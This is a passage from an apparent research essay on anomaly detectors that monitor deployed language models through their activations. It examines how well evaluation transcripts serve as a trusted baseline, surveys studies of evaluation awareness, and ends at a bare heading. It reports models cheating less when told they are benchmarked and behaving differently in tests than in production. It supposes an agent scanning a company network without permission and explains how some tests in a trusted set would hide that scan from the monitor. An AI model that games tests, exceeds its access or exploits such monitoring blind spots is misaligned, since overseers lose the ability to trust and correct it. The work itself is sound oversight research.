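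For an anomaly detector, this resemblance is mildly reassuring, because a concept that is rare both in tests and in real use won't cause many false alarms. More false alarms would come from concepts that users activate often but tests rarely activate, and low coverage in the tests isn't enough to identify these. A developer would need to know how many of the concepts active in Chatbot Arena were missing from the ten benchmarks, but Bohacek and colleagues don't report this. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are also there to try models out, so their questions may resemble tests more than everyday use does.

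### Comparing one set of transcripts with another

Alibaba's Qwen team developed a more direct way to compare two datasets in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which accompanied a release of autoencoders for the company's open models. The team lists the features that are active at the last token of each sample. The combined list for a whole benchmark, $F(D)$, is its feature footprint. To see how quickly the footprint fills up, they take random subsets $S$ of $n$ samples and compute the average share they reach:

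$$c_n = \text{average of } \frac{|F(S)|}{|F(D)|} \text{ over subsets of size } n.$$

If this curve flattens early, most later samples activate features that earlier ones already activated. The team combined the curve with the size of the footprint into a redundancy score. Across 17 benchmarks, the score correlated at about 0.85 with a more compute-intensive measure based on how few questions are needed to rank 26 versions of a model correctly. GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, scored as more redundant than a 3,000-question general knowledge test.

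A flat curve means that more tests of the same kind will add little to the baseline. The existing tests may still not be enough. Each curve compares a benchmark with its own footprint and so must end at 100%, which means that even a set of a thousand arithmetic problems could produce a flat curve.

To compare benchmarks $A$ and $B$, the team computed the share of $A$'s features that $B$ also activates:

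$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|F(A) \cap F(B)|}{|F(A)|}.$$

MATH, a set of competition problems, covers 63% of GSM8K's features, but GSM8K covers only 10% of MATH's. Both percentages refer to the same shared features, so MATH must activate about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K. Some of this difference may come from the number of problems in each set, since each additional problem gives rare features another chance to fire.

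The Qwen team suggests that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K, which is reasonable for ranking models at low cost but could be a mistake for an anomaly detector. The 37% of GSM8K's features that MATH doesn't activate would leave the trusted set unless some other test activated them, and a detector that counts unseen features would then flag them. A developer that trims its evaluations to save money may therefore widen the gaps in its baseline without noticing.

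The same formula would work for real conversations, $R$, and an evaluation suite, $E$. The developer would run both through the model, read the same layer at the same tokens, and compute $\text{overlap}(R,E)$. Before release, the real conversations would have to come from users of an earlier model. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this calculation to find gaps in training data. It computes the share of relevant features in a large reference collection of text that a smaller dataset also activates. The remaining features, each with a human-readable label, are the ones the smaller dataset is missing.

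The answer depends on the cutoff for calling a feature active and on which tokens are read. When Li and colleagues raised the cutoff, the list of missing features generally became shorter because weak activations no longer counted. They take a feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the Qwen team uses only the last token, where its autoencoders allow at most 50 or 100 active features. A developer should presumably use the same tokens as the detector, since a feature that fires halfway through a conversation can't affect a detector that reads only the end.

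Evaluations can activate most of the features found in real conversations and still miss at least one feature in many of those conversations. Suppose 40,000 features are active somewhere in the real conversations and the evaluations activate 38,000 of them, an overlap of 95%. If each of the 2,000 missing features appears in one conversation in 5,000, the average conversation contains 0.4 of them. If they occur independently, about a third of conversations contain at least one. The proportion would be lower if the missing features tend to appear together, as the features of an untested language probably would. Reporting the share of conversations that contain a missing feature would be more useful than reporting the overlap.

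Evaluators can also use a list of missing features to choose what to test next. Li and colleagues had a language model write examples designed to activate each missing feature, then added them to the training data for a classifier of toxic text. The classifier improved steadily as the examples covered more of the missing features, but extra examples for the same features helped only a little. The second finding may not apply to nearest-neighbour detectors, where extra examples of the same kind do matter.

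Using benchmarks made from real conversations may not solve the problem. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an audit that scores benchmarks on eight dimensions, mostly to see how well they capture interaction with users. Chatbot Arena scored above zero on four of the eight, but Arena-Hard, a benchmark made by filtering Chatbot Arena's prompts, did so on only one. WildBench scored above zero on only two, even though it draws on more than a million real chatbot logs and includes conversation histories of up to five turns.

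The audit is about what benchmarks measure, but an anomaly detector needs only the activations and can ignore the grades, so WildBench's long histories would still be useful in a trusted set. However, the model writes only one reply to each history, so the transcripts never include it handling a user's response to something it has just written. Filtering is a more serious problem for the baseline because it changes which prompts the model receives.

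### Estimating what the tests have not shown

There is an old statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, while working on German ciphers. It needs only the number of observations, $n$, and the number of kinds that appear exactly once, $f_1$. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen is roughly

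$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a developer groups 10,000 evaluation transcripts by their activations and 300 of them are each alone in their cluster, we would expect about 3% (300/10,000) of further transcripts from the same tests to be of an unseen kind. This is because a transcript removed at random has a 3% chance of having been alone in its cluster, in which case the other 9,999 include nothing of its kind.

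In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this method to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to expose faults, and Böhme wanted to know how reassuring a long run without a fault should be. Part of the answer is the chance that the next input will trigger a new kind of behaviour, which the method estimates. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate, even though that fuzzer chooses new inputs partly based on old ones.

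Böhme limits the claim to behaviour within the fuzzer's search space, and the same limit applies to evaluations. The 3% describes further draws from the process that produced the tests. If no test is in Swahili, no Swahili transcript can count towards $f_1$, and the estimate is the same whether none or half of the model's users speak Swahili. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use the method to estimate risk in deployment, but they assume that the data are independent draws from the conditions in which the system will operate, which evaluation questions are not.

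In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 206,000 trusted examples fell into at most 200 clusters, so $f_1/n$ must have been below 0.1%. Yet their simpler detector raised many false alarms on the two harmless datasets missing from the trusted set.

Developers often run each question several times to average out chance variation, which can also make the estimate meaningless. If every question appears five times and its five transcripts fall in the same cluster, no cluster has exactly one member and the estimate drops to zero, even though the repeats cover nothing new. The developer would have to count distinct questions instead of runs. Even then, questions written from the same template are hardly independent samples.

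The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides transcripts into kinds. All coding could be one kind, for example, or debugging a payroll script could be a kind of its own. Pal and colleagues showed this effect with data from motion sensors that people wore during 14 activities, such as walking. When they split the activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, they got 78 kinds, and more of the data fell into kinds with few examples. With still finer categories on a second set of sensor data, about 95% of the activity belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. None of this involved language models, but the effect would apply to transcripts too, because dividing the same data into more kinds leaves fewer examples in each.

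Their main measure does suit nearest-neighbour detectors. For a minimum number of examples, $\tau$, it adds up the probability of every kind $x$ that has fewer:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[N_n(x) < \tau],$$

where $P(x)$ is how common the kind is and $N_n(x)$ is how many of the $n$ examples belong to it. A detector that uses the 20th nearest neighbour would need $\tau$ to be about 21. In the example above, the 300 solitary transcripts might be only a small part of the problem, because transcripts in clusters of 2 to 20 would also lack enough neighbours.

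With a sample of real conversations, the developer wouldn't need to extrapolate from the tests. It could cluster the conversations together with the evaluation transcripts and count how many of the conversations fall in clusters that contain no evaluations. If 200 out of 1,000 did, about 20% of real use would fall outside what the evaluations cover at that level of detail.

### What a count of features leaves out

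The 99% figure comes from small models and mostly short, self-contained questions. Developers now test much larger models, often as agents that use tools for hours, and nobody has published a similar analysis of these evaluations. They would probably activate a wider range of features, but users would also ask these models for a wider range of things, so the gap between evaluations and normal use could be larger or smaller.

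An autoencoder can measure only the concepts in its own dictionary. The three that Templeton and colleagues trained left up to 35% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. The model could list every London borough, but even the dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. If it appears once in a billion tokens, the dictionary may need around a billion working features to include it. Evaluations are also most likely to miss the rarest concepts, so measured coverage looks better than it is, because concepts without features aren't counted as missing.

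Many features also respond to the same idea in several languages, so a concept can count as covered even if every test that activated its feature was in English. Most of these studies read features at a single layer, so they may miss anything that depends on several layers working together. Li and colleagues suspect that complex reasoning is one example.

Familiar features can combine in unfamiliar ways, which I think is the most serious problem with the method as a whole.

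Bohacek and colleagues found that in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the features for Cuba and military conflict almost never appeared together, and neither did those for historical events and the Middle East. A search confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring.

A dictionary of 45,000 features has about a billion possible pairs. If 100 features are active at a time, each transcript shows 4,950 pairs at its last token, so 10,000 transcripts could show at most 5% of the total. Most of the other pairs would never occur in ordinary use either, but we can't tell from the tests which ones would. A detector that counts unseen features ignores combinations, while Mahalanobis distance responds to them strongly.

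Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. Their simpler detector ignores features that never fired on the trusted set, so its false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs must have come from features that had fired there but were now active at unusual strengths or in unusual combinations. Even if a suite of evaluations activated every feature in the dictionary, a detector built from it could still flag most ordinary conversations.

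## Do models process tests differently from real use?

The trusted set consists entirely of test transcripts, but the detector is applied to conversations from real use. If the model's activations reflect that difference, the detector could score ordinary conversations as unusual regardless of topic, because they lack an activation pattern that was present throughout the evaluations. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether it states this in its reasoning or only its activations show it.

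Evaluation awareness could also spoil the baseline less directly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the evaluation transcripts will record behaviour that may stop once the model is released. The detector would then treat the test behaviour as normal and the deployed behaviour as anomalous, even if the deployed behaviour were better.

Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples can tell test prompts from ordinary ones by their activations in nearly every model researchers have tried, although much of what they detect seems to be the prompts' layout. Nobody has measured how much this difference in activations would change an anomaly score computed without labels.

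### What labelled probes find

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for the signal in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They built their preferred probe from about 200 questions such as whether the model knew it was undergoing an evaluation, each with a "yes" or "no" answer already filled in. They averaged the activations at the answer separately for the test-like and the deployment-like answers, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

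$$v = \frac{\bar a_{\text{test}} - \bar a_{\text{deploy}}}{\lVert \bar a_{\text{test}} - \bar a_{\text{deploy}} \rVert}.$$

The score of a new prompt with $T$ tokens is its average projection onto this direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t(x) \cdot v.$$

The probe scored an AUROC of 0.816 on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark. Half of the prompts were test-like and half were deployment-like. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. Probes built the same way from other training data scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The researchers chose the layer where each probe scored highest on these same prompts, so the probe scores are slightly inflated.

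They then ran the probe on four sets of tests for deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of those about deliberate underperformance and 81% of those involving roleplay. It classified only 37% of the fourth set, whose short entries resemble real situations, as test-like. A trusted set with plenty of tests like these would vary more along the probe's direction, which would make a detector less sensitive to it. The probe also mistook some real use for tests, such as maths questions from ordinary users.

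In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from only 16 pairs of short prompts, which told the model that it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested the direction on WildChat, a set of real conversations that represented deployment, and MASK, a test of honesty. It separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters. WildChat and MASK also differ in subject and style, so the direction may be partly detecting those differences.

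The results varied a lot between layers. On several layers of the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, so the test prompts looked more like real use than the real conversations did. On the largest model, Nemotron, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to near chance, but averaging over all tokens restored the separation in the middle layers. A detector that reads only the last token of that model might therefore miss most of this signal, which would make it less likely to flag real use just for differing from tests.

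Olmo's developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could also check when the signal appeared. The base model already separated the two kinds of prompt. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, and then levelled off. The directions from the later stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. A developer who tests a fine-tuned checkpoint and releases a slightly later one would probably find the signal in almost the same direction.

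*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey, applied probes like those of Nguyen and colleagues to 35 open models. The highest AUROC was 0.86, on a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. In half the models, the probe worked best at a layer in the first 46% of the network. The survey also tested how well 37 models could identify evaluations by reading transcripts. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On almost every model, the probe did better than the model's own answers.

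Two studies disagree about whether the signal grows with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and report that the signal grows as a power law. They measured how far AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so 0.2 counted as much as 0.8. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because they did not fit the pattern, and suggested that Qwen might have seen test data during training.

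*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen, which the earlier study had left out. The AUROC for the Qwen 2.5 models rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. Manek also tried to get the models to complete the benchmark's questions from memory and found little sign that they could. The two studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama, so their measurements could both be right, but no power law could hold for every family.

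Manek also found that the best layer for the probe was almost at the end of the network in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but within the first few layers in those with 14 and 32 billion. A developer choosing which activations to store therefore can't avoid the signal by picking a layer that was free of it in another model.

### Layout or purpose?

Benchmark questions often have a recognisable format, such as four lettered options or the tidy wording of a school maths problem, while users mostly type whatever they want to know. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether probes were responding to a prompt's layout or to its purpose.

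Devbunova trained a "standard" probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using benchmark questions as the tests and users' requests, closely matched in length, as the deployment examples. To separate layout from purpose, Devbunova had another language model rewrite users' requests as exam questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test as tests in conversational form. Devbunova then trained a second, "paired" probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of each kind that each probe classified as tests.

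| Prompt | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark question | Exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening line of a test dialogue | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User's request | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User's request, rewritten | Exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the layout almost perfectly. It still classified users' requests as deployment after they were rewritten in an academic tone. Devbunova concludes that standard probes are poor evidence of evaluation awareness, but that a probe can learn to detect the real context when its training data break the link between context and layout.

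The second half of that conclusion is less secure. The paired probe had examples of all four groups in its training data, and with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can usually split four groups into two pairs however they are labeled. It's also hard to see how a model could detect an evaluation from the opening line of a dialogue. The probe may instead have learned the style of that one dataset and of the model that did the rewriting. Devbunova describes the dialogue set as an approximation, and the study covers one model.

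Nayan and colleagues reused Devbunova's prompts and found that layout also misled models' stated judgments. The best of 32 models scored an AUROC of 0.622 on those prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491. But when the researchers paraphrased the prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where the model's own answers got much worse. So the activations contain something that survives rewording, though it could be subject matter, which paraphrasing doesn't change.

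Layout is a serious problem for research on evaluation awareness, and it is also a problem for anomaly detectors. A researcher can decide that layout is irrelevant and design a probe that ignores it, but an anomaly detector has no labels, so it cannot learn that lettered options are incidental and that a lie in the answer is important. If most trusted transcripts are laid out like exams, a rambling message from a user can score as anomalous even if the model cannot tell whether it is being tested.

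Layout is easier to deal with than recognition, because a developer can see it in the text and vary it. Some evaluations already vary it. Both of Devbunova's probes classified every prompt in two collections of harmful requests as deployment, presumably because many of those prompts are plain instructions of the kind a user might type. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified most of the safety tests in their study as tests, so whether models seem to process tests differently from real use depends heavily on which tests a developer runs and which probe a researcher builds.

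### Recognition in commercial models

The probe studies all used open models, mostly small ones. For commercial models, the evidence comes mainly from the developers.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own runs and judge whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The transcripts included tests, live ChatGPT conversations, and replays, in which the model wrote a new reply to a conversation a user had begun earlier. Separately, a monitor checked how often the model's reasoning during the run considered how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

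| Source of transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoned about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 100% | 29.06% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |

GPT-5.2 identified nearly every test, including 98.9% of the runs from the test it found hardest to spot. Its reasoning suggests it relied largely on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

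The second column of figures may be the better guide for an anomaly detector. When asked whether a transcript is a test, a model looks for clues that it may not have looked for while solving the problem. On AIME, GPT-5.2 could identify the test almost every time when asked, but reasoned about oversight in fewer than 2% of runs. The stored activations come from the original run, so the near-100% figures probably exaggerate how prominent test recognition is in those activations.

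Anthropic tried to read a model's recognition of a test directly from its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, and a grader checked the descriptions of their activations. A transcript counted as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

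In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of being tested, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of whether the model does damage while coding, and less than 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

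Two further checks matched the researchers' predictions. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. Pushing the activations towards a "this is a test" direction raised measured awareness, and pushing them away lowered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still warn against treating a rate of 26% as the model's confidence, because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary and the descriptions sometimes include invented details. On a test in which the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method measured less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

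If the 50 tokens were independent, a rate of 26% per transcript would require a reference to testing at only about 0.6% of tokens. A detector that reads one token per conversation would then rarely read one of those tokens. The descriptions may omit something that the activations contain, as the blackmail result suggests, but they give little reason to think that recognition of a test dominates the activations throughout a run.

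The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Recognition rates measured on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 may also not hold for later models.

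### Does the model behave differently too?

A signal in the activations might not affect what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared model behavior in evaluations and production at OpenAI. They studied how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and other obstacles. All six models responded worse in evaluations than in comparable production situations. This is the opposite of what most people would expect, since the usual worry is that models behave better when they know they are being watched.

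Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect objectives moved performance in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong objective most often. For a baseline, the model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it is being tested. These guesses would vary between evaluations, and most would have no equivalent in a user's conversation.

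A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports the more familiar pattern, in which a model cheats less when told it is in a benchmark. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate was 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the model was told what the benchmark measures as well as that it was in one.

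Nayan and colleagues also got mixed results when they added different framings to harmful requests. Across 35 open models, compliance averaged 18.0% with no framing, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the reply. Both framings therefore lowered compliance. In a more direct experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they added the test direction to the activations at three layers. This made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, while pushing towards deployment made it less likely, with a change of 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect, so the signal does influence behaviour in that model.

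If a model's behaviour changes on release, a higher anomaly score is partly justified, because the model is doing something that did not appear in the tests. But a reviewer who investigates the alarm might find only that the model no longer generates guesses about the purpose of an evaluation.

### Would the difference dominate an anomaly score?

A probe trained on labelled examples can find the difference between tests and real use because training with labels picks out the relevant direction. An anomaly detector adds up differences over thousands of directions, so a difference in one of them can be too small to detect in the total.

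AUROC gives a rough idea of the size of the difference. If the probe scores of tests and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Nguyen and colleagues' 0.816 corresponds to a gap of 1.27 standard deviations. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers in each activation list, so a typical trusted example has a Mahalanobis distance of about 90.51. A shift of 1.27 standard deviations in one direction would raise that to 90.52.

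A higher probe AUROC doesn't show how much the gap between tests and real use affects the detector's total score. A gap of six standard deviations gives an almost perfect AUROC, yet it hardly changed the total score in the earlier example with 4,096 numbers. A gap of 60 standard deviations would dominate the total score, but its AUROC would also be practically 1.0.

The consistency of the signal across the trusted set limits how much it can contribute. Suppose recognition of a test is simply on or off, and on in a fraction $p$ of the trusted transcripts. A deployed conversation in which it is off then lies

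$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

standard deviations from the trusted average in that direction. For $p = 0.26$, the SWE-bench figure for Opus 4.6, this is 0.6. For $p = 0.95$ it would be 4.4. In the example with 4,096 numbers, crossing a threshold set for 1% false alarms took a gap of nearly 15, which requires recognition in about 99.5% of the trusted transcripts. Recognition alone therefore seems unlikely to swamp a Mahalanobis score, unless almost no transcript is free of it. Layout, length, tone and subject could easily do so together, since their contributions add up.

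A detector that instead counts active features that never fired in testing would ignore the loss of a feature, so its count would rise only if real use activated new ones. The simpler detector of Chen and colleagues is probably the most sensitive to such a loss, because it scores only a few frequent features, and one for exam questions could well be among them. The absence of that feature would then count directly towards the score. But one of the two unfamiliar datasets that caused false alarms for this detector was itself a multiple-choice test, so a missing test signal can't fully explain those alarms.

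To measure the effect properly, a developer could take several thousand harmless tasks and write each in two versions, one as a test and one as an ordinary request with the same content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already done this kind of rewriting, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The developer would fit a detector to the test versions of half the tasks, set its threshold to flag 5% of the test versions of the other half, and run it on the ordinary versions of that other half. Both versions have the same subject and difficulty, so a false alarm rate well above 5% would have to come from the change of form.

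Real conversations would then show how much of the total problem this accounts for. For Mahalanobis distance, let $z$ be a new activation after rescaling so that the trusted set has a spread of 1 in each of its $n$ dimensions. Let $u$ be the average direction from test version to ordinary version, computed on the first half of the tasks and scaled to length 1. Over a sample of real conversations, the share of the excess distance that lies along $u$ is

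$$\frac{\text{mean of } (u \cdot z)^2 - 1}{\text{mean of } \lVert z \rVert^2 - n}.$$

Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared distance of real conversations is 4,600, and the mean square along $u$ is 26. The share is then 25 out of 504, or about 5%, and the developer should look elsewhere for the cause of the false alarms. If the share were 80%, removing that direction from the activations before scoring should eliminate most of the false alarms. The developer would then have to confirm that the detector still catches known misconduct, because the direction might carry some of the misconduct signal too.

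A third version of each task could show whether the detector responds to the exam layout or to the model's recognition that it is being tested. This version would keep the exam layout but make clear that a real person needed the answer, such as a student who had pasted in a question from last year's paper. If those prompts scored like the tests, the detector would be responding mainly to layout, and the developer could reduce the problem by varying how the evaluations look. If they scored like the ordinary requests, the cause would be something else about being tested, and varying the layout would not remove it.

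## How does the design of the evaluations change what is flagged later?

A detector flags what differs from the evaluations, so by choosing the evaluations, a developer also chooses, mostly without meaning to, what the detector will flag after release. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair some failing tests in a company's payments software. The agent works for three hours and takes 200 actions, nearly all of them ordinary, such as reading files and editing code. Near the end, it can't reach a database that one test needs, so it scans the company's internal network for machines that might host the database, without asking anyone.

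Suppose the detector scores the model's activations just before each action. The table shows what it would probably flag with different trusted sets.

| Trusted set | The ordinary coding | The network scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short question-and-answer tests | Flagged | Flagged |
| Those plus agentic coding tests | Normal | Flagged |
| Those plus offensive security tests | Normal | Normal |

Suppose a model scans a network during a long coding session. If the trusted set contains only question-and-answer tests, the detector raises an alarm within the first few actions, because nothing in the set resembles an agent deep into a long job. The same would happen in every other long coding session, so the operator would soon raise the threshold or exempt coding altogether, and the scan would then go unnoticed. Adding agentic coding tests makes the ordinary work look normal, so the scan stands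 out. Adding offensive security tests, which measure whether the model can break into computers, makes the scan look normal too, and the detector flags nothing, because the transcripts of those tests are full of network scans.

A hundred offensive security runs in a suite of 20,000 could be enough to hide the scan from a Mahalanobis score. In the earlier example with 4,096 numbers per activation, a typical input had to lie nearly 15 standard deviations from the trusted average to be flagged. A group that makes up 0.5% of the trusted set, as those hundred runs would, can't have its centre more than about 14 standard deviations from that average. The agent in the example started its scan unprompted, whereas agents in the tests are told to run one, but a distance score gives that difference no special weight.

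Nobody has compared how different evaluation designs change what an anomaly detector later flags. Experiments have tested some of the design choices, though many used labelled probes instead of anomaly detectors.

### Difficulty, names and answers

The most direct evidence comes from the "quirky" models described earlier, which follow a faulty rule when a prompt contains certain names. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created the first of them, covering 12 topics, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model given Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

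The researchers ranked the questions in each topic by difficulty. The trusted set contained Alice's answers to the easiest quarter, and the detector had to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. It scored an average AUROC of 0.95.

In the original task, every trusted prompt and every normal test prompt contained the word "Alice", but no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could do well just by responding to the missing name. Johnston and colleagues removed this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve others of each kind, so the normal test prompts also contained unfamiliar names. With these extra names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B did worse or no better on every topic except modular addition, and much worse on many.

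Evaluation suites contain many constants like "Alice", such as a repeated opening instruction, fictional company, or folder of files. In the 2023 experiment, the constant made the detector look better than it was because the harmless test prompts shared it. Harmless conversations in deployment won't share a test suite's constants, so a detector with the same sensitivity would raise false alarms.

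With the extra names in place, Johnston and colleagues got these average AUROCs:

| Setting | What the detector compares | Scoring method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Effects of components on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
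| Online | Effects of components on the answer | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Online | Effects of components on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Online | Effects of components on a probe | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |

Quantum entropy gives extra weight to the direction in which the new batch varies most compared with the trusted set. Access to the new batch didn't help every method. On Mistral, two other offline detectors averaged 0.778 and 0.828, below the best online ones. On Llama, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoder features, which scored 0.729 and 0.737. Small gaps between the methods probably mean little, since EleutherAI's earlier account of the work, which used slightly different topics, gives 0.871 instead of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral.

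Scores varied sharply by subject, which the overall averages don't show. On Llama, arithmetic topics averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 across detectors, while no other topic averaged above 0.53. Part of this gap is because Llama had failed to learn the faulty rule on some of the other topics.

Two topics also had a flaw that a developer could easily reproduce by accident. In SciQ, a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population topic, which asks whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, had an equally extreme shift. The detectors on Mistral averaged only 0.524 on SciQ but 0.909 on population, so a lopsided answer key doesn't always ruin a baseline. SciQ is still a warning. Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the correct and faulty groups lay in the activations:

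$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the two groups' centres and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of both groups together. Few detectors did badly when $S$ was above 0.1, and SciQ was the notable exception. The information was in the activations, but the trusted set seems to have pointed the detector in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that when the right answer is "false" and the faulty rule gives "true", the faulty answer is the one that resembles the trusted set.

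The effect of difficulty alone is harder to isolate in these results because the names changed along with it, but EleutherAI's plots show it for the population topic. Halfway through the network, the direction of greatest variation separated correct from faulty answers, and the next direction separated the trusted easy questions from the normal hard ones. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction may track city size, which the researchers used to define difficulty.

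AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a shift like that would give an operator, because it compares hard anomalous questions with hard normal ones. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group and are centred on 0 for easy questions, 5 for hard normal questions and 8 for hard anomalous ones. AUROC would be 0.98, but a threshold that flags 5% of the easy questions (about 1.6) would also flag almost every hard question, normal or anomalous. Mallen and colleagues warn in a footnote that it may be difficult to choose a threshold when the trusted examples are easy and the normal cases include hard ones.

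Unlike in these experiments, a developer's evaluations would usually be harder than deployment, because designers write tests to be hard and most users' requests are easy. None of the experiments fitted a detector on hard questions and tested it on easy ones. A developer who trusts only successful runs would shift the baseline back towards easy tasks, and might then get false alarms when users ask for something difficult.

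### Breadth

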